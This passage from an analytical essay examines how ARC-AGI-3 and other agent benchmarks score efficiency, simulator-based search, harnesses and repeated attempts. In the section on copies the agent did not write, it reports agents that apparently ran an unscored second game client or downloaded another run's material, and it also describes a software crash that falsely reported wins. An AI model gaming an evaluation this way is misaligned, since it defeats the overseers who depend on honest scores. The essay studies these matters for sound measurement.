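Unlike RHAE, the contest score did not square the ratio of human to agent actions. Rudakov and colleagues published the explorer's median number of actions for each level, so readers can estimate its RHAE on any level with a reasonable figure for human actions.

In vc33, the human baseline is about four actions on level 1 and about 50 on level 6. For another game, lp85, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the number of actions a language-model agent took on each level. The agent took 153 actions on level 6 and between 11 and 23 on each of the others, and scored 84.16% on the game under the launch rules. If it lost points only on level 6, its score on that level was about 0.05, which puts the human baseline there at about 34 actions (153 × √0.05). For the other levels, the agent's own counts have to substitute for human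 baselines.

| Game and level | Reference | Explorer's median | Plain ratio | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vc33, level 1 | 4 (people) | 9 | 44% | 20% |
| vc33, level 6 | 50 (people) | 69,000 | 0.07% | 0.00005% |
| lp85, level 1 | 17 (agent) | 143 | 12% | 1.4% |
| lp85, level 2 | 11 (agent) | 2,900 | 0.4% | 0.001% |
| lp85, level 6 | 34 (inferred) | 13,000 | 0.3% | 0.0007% |
| lp85, level 7 | 19 (agent) | 335 | 6% | 0.3% |

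In one of its five runs, the explorer finished all eight levels of lp85. A score based on levels completed would give that run 100%. With the median counts for every level, and later levels weighted more heavily as in RHAE, the plain ratio gives about 1.7% and RHAE about 0.1%. Most of the drop from 100% therefore comes from dividing by the number of actions, and squaring the ratio lowers the score only slightly further for a searcher this slow.

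These figures are rough. The launch rules gave no credit for beating the human baseline, so people may well have needed more actions on lp85 than the agent did. The games have also changed since the preview, when vc33 had nine levels instead of seven, so levels with the same number may be different puzzles. Even if every reference for lp85 were three times as high, though, the run would still score less than 1%.

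An official test would be even harsher because of the cutoff at five times the human baseline. The baseline on the first level of lp85 is 17 actions, which would make the limit 85. The explorer's fastest run took 106, so it would have scored zero on a game it can finish.

The first level of vc33 is the exception. The explorer typically needed nine actions there, and its luckiest run took five, which would earn 64%. With so few options to try, a blind search takes only a few more actions than an intelligent one, so the action count isn't a reliable way to distinguish them.

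### Screening the games against random play

The foundation conceded after the contest that some of the preview games had been "too friendly to random search", and it responded mainly by changing the games. Brute force therefore scores low on the released benchmark partly because of how the foundation chose its games, not only because of the scoring formula.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation runs several automatic checks on each new game. In one, a program plays at random for up to 50,000 steps and should not beat any level by chance. In a longer check of a million steps, random play must never beat any level after the tutorial. A third check, also a million steps long, covers all levels and is mainly meant to find crashes and other faults.

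The foundation also maps each level much as the graph explorer does, recording screens and the actions that link them. It uses the map to calculate or bound the chance that random play wins, which must be no more than 1 in 10,000. It allows higher odds on some tutorial levels. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, about 28 times the usual limit.

These checks are aimed at random play, and a program that keeps records can need far fewer actions. A hypothetical game might have 12 rooms in a row with four buttons in each, where one button opens the next room and the other three send the player back to the start. Random play gets through once in about 16.8 million tries, so the game passes the 1 in 10,000 rule, and a million random steps would have less than a 5% chance of beating it. The graph explorer never needs to press the same wrong button twice. Even if it tests every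 wrong button in every room and walks back each time, it finishes within 246 actions.

This game would therefore pass screening, and only the action count could show that the explorer was searching. Suppose people notice a pattern in the correct buttons after a few rooms and finish in 40 actions. The explorer can't use the pattern, and its 246 actions would give it an RHAE of about 3%.

The weighting's effect on the real games is harder to establish because the foundation has not published both completed levels and RHAE for a search program on the same screened, private games. One contest entry, described in *Explore Before You Solve*, is based on breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of actions before longer ones. Its reported leaderboard score of 0.30 probably means 0.3%, not the 30% given in the paper, because *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports an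 official contest score of 16.53, which can only be a percentage. The search program's score doesn't show whether it failed to finish levels or used many actions to finish them.

Developers have moved away from this kind of search as well. ARC Prize (2026) announced that language-model agents took all three places in the next round of prizes, which closed in June 2026. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, took first place. The action count may have encouraged the switch, but over the same period the games also became harder to brute-force and the models improved a great deal.

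Efficiency-weighted scores do penalize blind search of the environment, as their defenders claim. The explorer could finish a game and earn about a thousandth of the credit it would get from a levels-only score, and no plausible correction to the baselines would raise its score much. This holds only for levels with many options, where searching takes many actions.

### Does the penalty discourage useful exploration?

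*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* calls the squared ratio a "Quadratic Exploration Penalty". Such a penalty might teach agents to guess instead of experimenting.

*Explore Before You Solve* varied how many actions an agent spends exploring before it makes a plan. The agent was built on a language model with half a billion parameters. On five public games, it solved none with no exploring actions, two with one, one with three, and two with five. On all 25 public games, it won four and scored 0.2116 with either one or five exploring actions, though the games it won were not all the same. Taken at face value, these results suggest that some exploration helps and that increasing it from one action to five does no harm.

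The study can't support even that claim. The paper's version of RHAE caps the score for a game at 1.15², or 1.3225. Four wins at that cap, averaged over 25 games, give exactly the agent's score of 0.2116, so every win must have earned the maximum and the penalty never reduced the score for a win. The agent scored zero without exploration because its planner is designed not to act until it has a hypothesis. A simpler agent with 50 actions and no separate exploration phase won eight games and scored 0.388.

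The wins are also doubtful. The agent won ft09 with a single action, although the game has six levels and took Symbolica's agent about 120 actions. In four runs, the game software logged an error just before reporting that win. The paper separately reports that in 18 of the 25 games, including ft09, a click without coordinates crashes the software, which then reports a victory. It states that its agent did not exploit this fault, but no other explanation fits as well. In the same study, random play won no games in 200 actions, which is hard to believe if one ordinary action can win ten of them.

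This also undermines the paper's broader claim that unintelligent strategies suffice in every public game. In ls20, for example, a player has to carry a symbol through several transformations to a matching goal. The paper reports winning the game by repeating one action 129 times, but it seems much more likely that the software misreported the result.

The answer is clearer from arithmetic than from the experiment. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. A careful agent that experiments first always takes 20 actions and scores 25%. A gambling agent acts on its first guess, taking 10 actions when it is right and 30 when it is wrong. If it is right half the time, it also averages 20 actions, but its average score is 56%. An unsquared ratio would also favour the gambler, though by less, at 67% to 50%.

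The preference reverses for agents that need about as many actions as people. A careful agent that always takes 10 actions scores 100%, while one that takes 5 or 15 with equal probability averages 80%, because the cap limits its gain from a lucky guess. So the squared penalty mainly discourages careful exploration by agents that need more actions than people, as every frontier model did when the benchmark came out.

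## Agents that search inside a model instead of in the game

The squared penalty discourages an agent from experimenting in the game, but RHAE doesn't count reasoning, tool calls or code, so the agent can experiment elsewhere without lowering its score. It can make a few moves to learn the rules, write a program that imitates the game, use the program to search for a solution, and then enter only the winning moves. Agents that can do this now use fewer actions than people, but that doesn't settle whether they generalize or just do searches that RHAE doesn't count.

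### How such an agent plays

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an early agent of this kind on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its instructions amount to a loop:

1. Make some moves and record every screen.
2. Write a program that recreates the starting position, predicts what each action does and draws the resulting screen.
3. Replay all past moves in the program and compare its screens with the recorded ones. If any cell differs, fix the program.
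4. Simplify the program by replacing special cases with general rules, which are more likely to hold on the next level.
5. Search the program for a sequence of moves that finishes the level.
6. Enter those moves in the real game one at a time. If a real screen differs from the predicted one, stop and go back to step 2.

With GPT-5.5, this agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) gives a clear example of the loop. In the game ka59, the player puts coloured pieces into matching sockets, and pistons can carry a piece past a barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 6 with a program in which every piston extends downwards, as they had on earlier levels. The agent searched all 6,888 positions that the program could reach and found no solution. One piston was mounted on the floor, so the agent guessed that pistons extend away from the surface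 they are attached to. The first move of its new plan also tested part of this guess, and the twelfth carried a piece upwards through a barrier as predicted. The agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

A search of that size in the game itself would have taken at least 6,887 actions, because each action reaches at most one new position. Finishing after that many actions would earn a score of about 0.04% on the level, but the official cutoff would have stopped the agent at 660. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the maximum score of 115% by searching in its own program instead.

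On the last level of ka59, the same agent took only three actions during a long stretch of reasoning and reprogramming, then finished with 88 more in quick succession. Lehmann and colleagues point out that an action count doesn't measure that reasoning and reprogramming.

### Copies the agent did not write

An agent can also get a simulator without inferring anything about the game. Rodionov audited runs from before the test environment was properly sealed. One agent appears to have started a second game client, the program it plays through, and tested moves there without being scored. Another appears to have downloaded material from someone else's run of the same game. Agents with fewer instructions were more likely to look for such loopholes. Rodionov discarded these results, cut off general internet access, removed the names of the games and blocked second clients, which the official competition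 also blocks.

As with the copied door panel, an evaluator who saw only the action counts could not have told these runs from honest ones.

### How much does the simulator add?

Rodionov's next study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. It compared four versions of the agent:

- The textual agent only had to keep a written description of the rules.
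- The executable agent also had to maintain a simulator and planning code.
- The simplification agent got repeated prompts to simplify its simulator.
- The verification agent got those prompts too, and had to make its simulator reproduce every recorded screen, with ready-made programs for checking it.

Each version played each public game once per setting. The table gives scores out of 100, with millions of weighted tokens in brackets. The weights follow OpenAI's prices, so a token the model reads counts for much less than one it writes.

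| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

The verification agent scored highest in every setting, but in the strongest one it beat the textual agent by only 2.3 points and used more than three times as many tokens. Requiring the agent to maintain a simulator without the extra help lowered its score in three of the four settings. A better model or more reasoning effort improved every version, usually more than switching versions did.

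With one run per game, small gaps in this table mean little. On one game, the verification agent scored 100 with GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort but only 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at the same effort. One such drop lowers the average by nearly four points, more than the 2.3 points separating the best agent from the simplest in the bottom row.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the textual agent scored 96.0 and finished all 183 public levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The verification agent scored 98.8 with 7,758 actions but again used more than three times as many tokens. The study concludes that the agent didn't need a permanent simulator, at least on these games, which were public before OpenAI released the model.

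The textual agent could still run Python, and may well have searched with short scripts that it then threw away. This would barely raise its token count, because a script that tries a million positions uses processor time but almost no tokens.

Lehmann and colleagues made a similar comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent without a simulator, which could again run code, scored 79.1 and finished 157 levels. An agent that could call a helper model to build a simulator scored 88.5 and finished 166 levels, at an estimated 6% higher cost. On the levels both finished, the agent with the helper used 19% fewer actions.

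They repeated the comparison in November 2026 with newer models and three runs per condition, and the score no longer separated the agents. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 without a simulator, using 7,014 actions and $49 for all 25 games. It also scored 100 when the harness required a simulator to be repaired after every wrong prediction, using 6,277 actions and $335. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote some search code but almost never built a simulator unless the harness required it. Both still averaged more than 98 in every condition.

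### GPT-6 Astra and the human baseline

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% for $18,817 in the Provider Adapter, where the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and the software condenses long conversations.

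That is about $342 per game. The people in the foundation's study earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra used far fewer actions than people did but cost much more.

The amount of reasoning mattered less than the memory. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including "none". In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. This is some evidence that the model didn't get its score through long internal searches. The evidence isn't strong, because the most expensive adapter run was the one with reasoning set to "none".

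ARC Prize says that, before Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, even on games that AI could finish. It still thinks this is true of brute-force programs, but it now describes frontier models as almost binary, because once a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If that is right, counting actions adds little to counting finished levels when comparing frontier models.

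ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. Astra wrote simulators, search algorithms and planners for each game. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added combat rules and, after that, moving patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize cautions that its human players had no code interpreter or notepad, so these results describe a model combined with its tools.

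### One model, seven harnesses

The gap between Astra's two official scores had a precedent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

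Other harnesses raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score much further. All of these results are for the model at maximum effort on the public games, though the limits on actions and spending differed.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's version, with reasoning kept and old messages summarized | 38.3 |
| Codex, with notes and code | 62.3 |
| Rodionov's textual agent | 96.0 |
| *Schema* | 96.7 |
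| Rodionov's verification agent | 98.8 |
| *Tycho* | 100.0 |

The Codex result comes from *Schema*, which used it as a comparison for its own harness. Rodionov's textual agent also ran in Codex with notes and code but scored 34 points higher. The model and the basic tools were the same, so prompts, action limits and chance must account for that gap. Scores of 13 and 100 for one model can't both measure how well it generalizes, and an evaluator needs a principle for choosing between them.

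According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet rules out harnesses that developers built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. The distinction seems sensible, because a model's memory of its own reasoning is part of how people ordinarily use it, whereas a harness tuned on the public games may contain an engineer's solutions to them.

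Lehmann and Vahdati found evidence that tuning carries over poorly to other games. They had models write their own harnesses and revise them twice using feedback from five games. Scores on those five rose by 8.4 points on average, while scores on 20 other games rose by 2.8, with a 95% interval that included zero.

By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller or older models were far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. The harness still affects the top scores. Lehmann and colleagues report that the best verified score in the standard harness was 81.2%, also by Claude Fable 5.2. They put the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score at $4,100, about a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% had cost two months earlier.

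### Is planning in a learned model a kind of search?

One view is that building an accurate simulator is generalization, however much the agent searches inside it, because the agent has seen only a few positions and the simulator has to predict the rest. In ka59, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every position its program could reach without success, because it had the wrong rule about pistons. More computing would not have helped, but a better guess about how pistons work did, and the agent made that guess before it had seen one push upwards. With the right rules, the search can be very small. On a level of the maze game with guards, the same model found a 12-move route after its program had examined just 33 positions. A person who has learned the rules of a maze also tries out routes mentally, and we wouldn't usually call that brute force.

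People who hold the opposite view can point to how much the search itself improves the score. *Schema* took the planning tool away from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and its score on the ten hardest public games fell from 72.9 to 59.2. On one level of ls20, the agent without the tool started with a program that had correctly reproduced all 252 moves so far. It took 233 actions to finish, while the agent with the tool took 65. Squaring the ratio makes the score with the tool about 13 times the score without it, before any cap. Both agents may have understood the rules equally well, but one had a quicker way to plan.

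An agent can search through possible rules as well as possible moves. It could write hundreds of simulators and keep whichever one reproduces the moves so far, much as Greenblatt's system sampled thousands of programs for each puzzle. It would have the same action count as an agent that guessed the rule immediately.

Some cases fit both views. Lehmann and colleagues report that in the last level of tr87, GPT-5.6 Sol combined a two-step translation rule from level 4 with the editable rule panels of level 5, which is a good example of reusing what it had learned. But it then had its program choose settings for 12 panels with seven positions each. The program must have narrowed down the nearly 14 billion combinations, because there are too many to try one by one. The agent finished in 24 actions, against a human baseline of 146, and some of that advantage surely came from using a program to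 search the combinations.

Training on similar games could also produce a low action count. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, up from a previous best of 7.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic could have paid people to label useful moves and failed attempts on similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring well. The article doesn't claim that Anthropic trained on the actual games, and there is no direct evidence that it did.

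Results on a different benchmark make it less likely that training on ARC-style games is the whole explanation. *Schema* reports that GPT-6 Astra, in a plain harness at maximum effort, won 19 of the 21 public games in DiG-bench, whose hidden-rule games use text instead of coloured grids. DiG-bench came out in August 2026 and GPT-6 at the start of September, so OpenAI had little time to train on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the full set of 70 games. The two results aren't directly comparable because the sets of games differ, but they suggest that newer models are better at discovering rules in general.

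For the best current agents, the argument for generalization is the stronger one, because search in a badly wrong simulator rarely finds a plan that works. But the evidence for it is the simulator's accuracy and success on other benchmarks, not the action count.

### Levels passed without learning the rule

Even a quick finish in a new game can come from a misunderstanding. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored below 1% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

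Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the wrong assumption that a click teleported the active character. The level could be completed despite this error. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. In ar25, it correctly identified mirrored movement on the first level and discovered on the second that the mirror's axis could move. It still failed because it also made up rules about punching holes.

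Opus scored 2.04% on ka59 as a whole, but an evaluator who looked only at the first level could easily have credited it with learning the game. The later levels exposed that mistake by requiring Opus to use the same rules, and the efficiency factor played no part.

The most common failure in the traces was identifying an action's effect without inferring a general rule from it. Opus identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never inferred that, to copy a target picture, it should rotate the container before pouring.

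*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, published in November 2026, attributes the failures to perception instead. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20, presenting the screen in several formats. When the model received the screen as a grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. With added structural descriptions and the ability to run code, it needed six, compared with about ten for people.

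This evidence is thin, however, because each format got a single trial on a single level. In another test, the model solved a harder level in six actions after receiving a briefing on its objects, but the briefing also explained the game's mechanics, so the test can't separate recognizing the objects from inferring the rules. The effect was much smaller in the paper's full runs, where its agent scored 59.4% on the public games without the automatic scene description and 63.5% with it. Poor perception probably holds some agents back a great deal on particular games, but these results don't show that perception largely determines performance across the benchmark.

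### Tests that could tell inference from search

An evaluator could ask the agent to predict the results of moves that nobody has tried yet. Replaying old moves, as in step 3 of Rodionov's loop, can't show which rule the agent has learned when several rules fit those moves. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *MEMENTO 3*. If every wall so far has stood in column 7, the rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the record equally well. Only a wall in another column shows which one the agent has learned. The most informative questions are therefore about positions where plausible rules predict different results.

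Lehmann and colleagues came close to such a test by checking what each Claude Opus 4.8 agent's simulator predicted before each move. When the harness repaired the simulator automatically, 88% of the checked predictions were right. When the agent decided whether to ask for repairs, only 16% were right, yet that agent scored five points higher in the game. It could reason without the simulator and may have understood rules that it never asked the helper to add to it. An evaluator should therefore question the agent as well as test its code.

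The questions should also cover what counts as winning. In the game sk48, one agent had a simulator that reproduced the moves it had seen, but the agent had misunderstood the goal. It carried out long plans towards several wrong targets and used 314 actions without finishing a level.

Changing a rule partway through would test whether the agent is still learning. In the locked-door puzzle, for example, the evaluator could reverse the lamps so they light for wrong colours. An agent that uses the evidence should notice within a few presses that its predictions have failed, while one that relies on practice with ordinary lamp panels may keep misreading them. The number of extra actions after the change would measure learning better than the total number of actions, because both agents might have been equally quick before the change.

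*Schema* shows how much this ability can vary with the harness. On one level of ls20, an agent that didn't check its predictions assumed it could use refuelling stations repeatedly. It took 42 more actions after the first sign that it was wrong, and ran out of energy. The full version of the harness stops a plan at the first wrong prediction.

Evaluators can also hold computation fixed. The ARC Prize competition gives each entry nine hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet access. Under those limits, the agent from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* scored 16.53% on hidden games, far below its results on the public ones. The drop doesn't all come from unfamiliar games, because the agent needed 8.2 hours for the 25 public games and the hidden set is larger.

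Lehmann and colleagues estimated how their Claude Opus 4.8 agents would have scored if each game had stopped at a given cost. At $100 per game, the agent without a simulator was ahead of two of the three that had one, because those two had not yet gained enough from their simulators to make up for the cost of building them. At $750, the agent without a simulator scored lowest of the four. A curve of score against budget would show both rankings.

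Capping the number of positions a planner may examine would measure this more directly. With a cap of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol could still have found its 12-move route through the maze, which took 33 positions, but it could not have checked all 6,888 positions in ka59. Such a cap is hard to enforce on a model that also searches in its reasoning. It also doesn't control for practice during training, so evaluators need new kinds of games or changed rules to do that.

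## What repeated attempts show about search and skill

In the locked-door puzzle, an agent that started over after each failure was scored as using only three presses, because the evaluator didn't count its failed attempts. Evaluators of language models have two standard ways of counting attempts.

### Two measures of repeated success

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. pass@k suits programming, where tests can identify a working attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

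A single batch of k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually run a larger number, n, and count the successes, c. For each task they then calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n were all failures. Suppose an agent succeeds once in ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 126 of them leave out the success, so pass@5 is 0.5. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this estimator over using the observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.41 here and is too low on average. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Both estimators assume independent attempts, so they don't describe an agent that takes notes from one attempt to the next.

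### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose agent A always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task 10% of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10% | 10% |
| pass@10 | 10% | 65% |
| pass@22 | 10% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 10% | 1% |

Suppose agent A always solves the same tenth of the tasks and fails the rest, while agent B has a 10% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but with ten attempts per task, A's pass@10 is still 10% while B's is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Comparing pass@1 with pass@10 therefore shows how each agent's success is spread over tasks, which an ordinary success rate doesn't show. It doesn't show how either agent succeeds. B may understand every task but make a careless slip nine times in ten, or it may be guessing at random among ten options on each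 attempt, which would give the same numbers. A may have learned a method that works on a tenth of the tasks, or it may have memorized their answers.

Penalizing extra attempts doesn't show whether B is careless or guessing either, because both would get the same score. If the evaluator allows up to ten attempts and divides each success by the number it took, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.24. The penalty reduces B's score from 6.5 times A's to 2.4 times.

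*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of agents to argue that pass@k can mislead when k is large. On probability problems with only 30 different answers among them, a small language model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. An agent guessing blindly among those 30 answers would reach 97% with 100 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for the same reason. Evaluators who want to keep such tests could plot a guesser's pass@k next to the agent's.

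Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. This can change how models rank. On a set of integration problems, two models trained with different methods had average success rates of 59.7% and 58.6%. But the first solved only 48.7% of the problems in at least 80% of its attempts, while the second solved 56.3%. The measure filters out lucky guesses well, but not memorized answers, because an agent gives those every time.

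### Thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 independent answers per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, they ran 250 complete attempts per bug. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On contest programming, Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Repetition did not help the Pythia models, which solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

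The steady rise in results over several orders of magnitude can be explained without assuming that the models kept finding new approaches. On one task with success rate p, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average over many tasks improves more slowly, following a power law, only if the benchmark has enough tasks with success rates close to zero. The shape of the curve therefore comes from the mix of tasks, and a model can produce it even if its chance of solving each task is the same on every attempt.

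Brown and colleagues also checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. They read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B to school mathematics problems and found that over 90% followed valid steps. Excluding one problem with a wrong answer key, 11 of 12 solutions were sound on problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time. Those 12 solutions cover only four problems, but unlike pass rates alone, they give direct evidence that an agent can resemble B without guessing.

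### Steady and unsteady agents in 2026

Current agents also differ in how their successes are distributed across tasks. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 250 software repositories with security holes, without telling them what or where the holes were. Each agent made four attempts to patch each repository. A patch had to block the attack and leave the software working. The table shows three of the agents, with pass^4 calculated from the number of tasks each agent solved on all four attempts.

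| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% | $0.04 |

GPT-6 Astra is closest to agent A, with mixed results on only 44 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is closer to agent B, with mixed results on 92, and it overtook Astra when given four attempts. Its two-task lead could easily be luck, but it had trailed by 6.6 points on single attempts. Astra's consistency may not reflect skill. Refusals counted as failures, so an agent whose safety filter always blocked certain tasks would also look like A.

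*Bank-World* (2026) found a sharper contrast on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. A Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once (76% pass@8) but none all eight times (0% pass^8), while a Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once (68%) and six all eight times (24%). A bank would surely prefer Opus for unsupervised work.

Extra attempts helped GPT-6 Astra more on the game-development tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026). It solved 11 of 29 tasks (38%) on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 (62%) within three. With the same 38% chance on every task, it would have solved about 76% within three attempts. Its successes were concentrated on certain tasks, and it solved ten of the 18 on all three attempts.

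### Recognizing the right answer

pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt works, even if nobody could tell which one. In the locked-door puzzle, the door opens when the code is right, so an agent can retry without any judgement of its own. Many real tasks give no such signal. With 100 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B on a set of harder mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems. With 10,000 they found one for 98.4%. But the best of their methods for choosing a final answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

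One of those methods was majority voting, which submits the most common answer. It can't select a correct answer that the model rarely gives, however many samples it has. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reanalysed the school mathematics samples and found that voting levelled off at 87%, although every problem had a correct answer among its samples. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports something similar for models that locate items on a computer screen. Always choosing the best of eight guesses would raise accuracy by 5 to 11 points over a single guess, but choosing the most central guess changed it by −1.4 to +0.3 points.

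In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested whether models can recognize success in longer tasks. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, make 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks, then asked several models to pick the attempt most likely to have worked.

| Who picks the attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 54.2% |
| GLM-5.2, a much stronger model | 64.6% |
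| A perfect judge | 85.0% |

On one task from a harder benchmark, Qwen succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes, so it couldn't tell which attempt was correct. Recognizing success is therefore a separate skill from completing the task, and pass@k counts the task as solved whether or not the agent has that skill.

### How false positives cap the gain

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The agent retries until the checker accepts something, then submits it. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that the submitted answer is correct is:

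p / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts can't raise the chance. Agent B has a p of 0.1 on every task. If f is 0.05, 69% of its submitted answers are correct, so it can't solve more than 69% of tasks however many attempts it makes. The formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a solve rate of 55% within ten attempts, compared with 65% under a perfect checker. On a task with a p of 0.01, the chance of solving it is at most 17%. Agent A gains nothing from retrying, but within ten attempts it submits wrong work on 36% of all tasks.

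In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied repeated attempts at short programming problems when the checker accepts some wrong programs. They generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model, used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers subtracted points for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for additional attempts.

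The checker can also be inconsistent. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass a fix on one run and fail it on another. On those problems, each new attempt gives the tests another chance to pass a bad fix.

A success after many failures suggests that each attempt had a low chance of being correct, which makes a false positive more likely. This is a good argument for discounting late successes. Human experts confirmed the pattern in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) when they rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems and found that a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. But the right discount depends on the checker. A program that checks formal proofs should accept no wrong ones, so a fixed penalty per attempt would needlessly mark down a proof found on the five-hundredth attempt, which is as good as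 one found on the first.

### Charging for steps and money

*OSWorld-Human* penalizes agents for the steps they take. Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of 369 computer tasks, and the researchers compared 16 agents with those counts. The most successful agent had a success rate of 41.4% but an efficiency score of 15.6%. It kept its lead, but among the six agents that worked from screenshots alone, the one with the lowest success rate, 23.7%, rose to third on efficiency. *OSWorld-Human* nevertheless describes the order of the agents as largely unchanged.

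Part of the drop in scores has nothing to do with successful tasks. The score also includes a multiplier for failures:

1 − (average steps on failed tasks / step limit)

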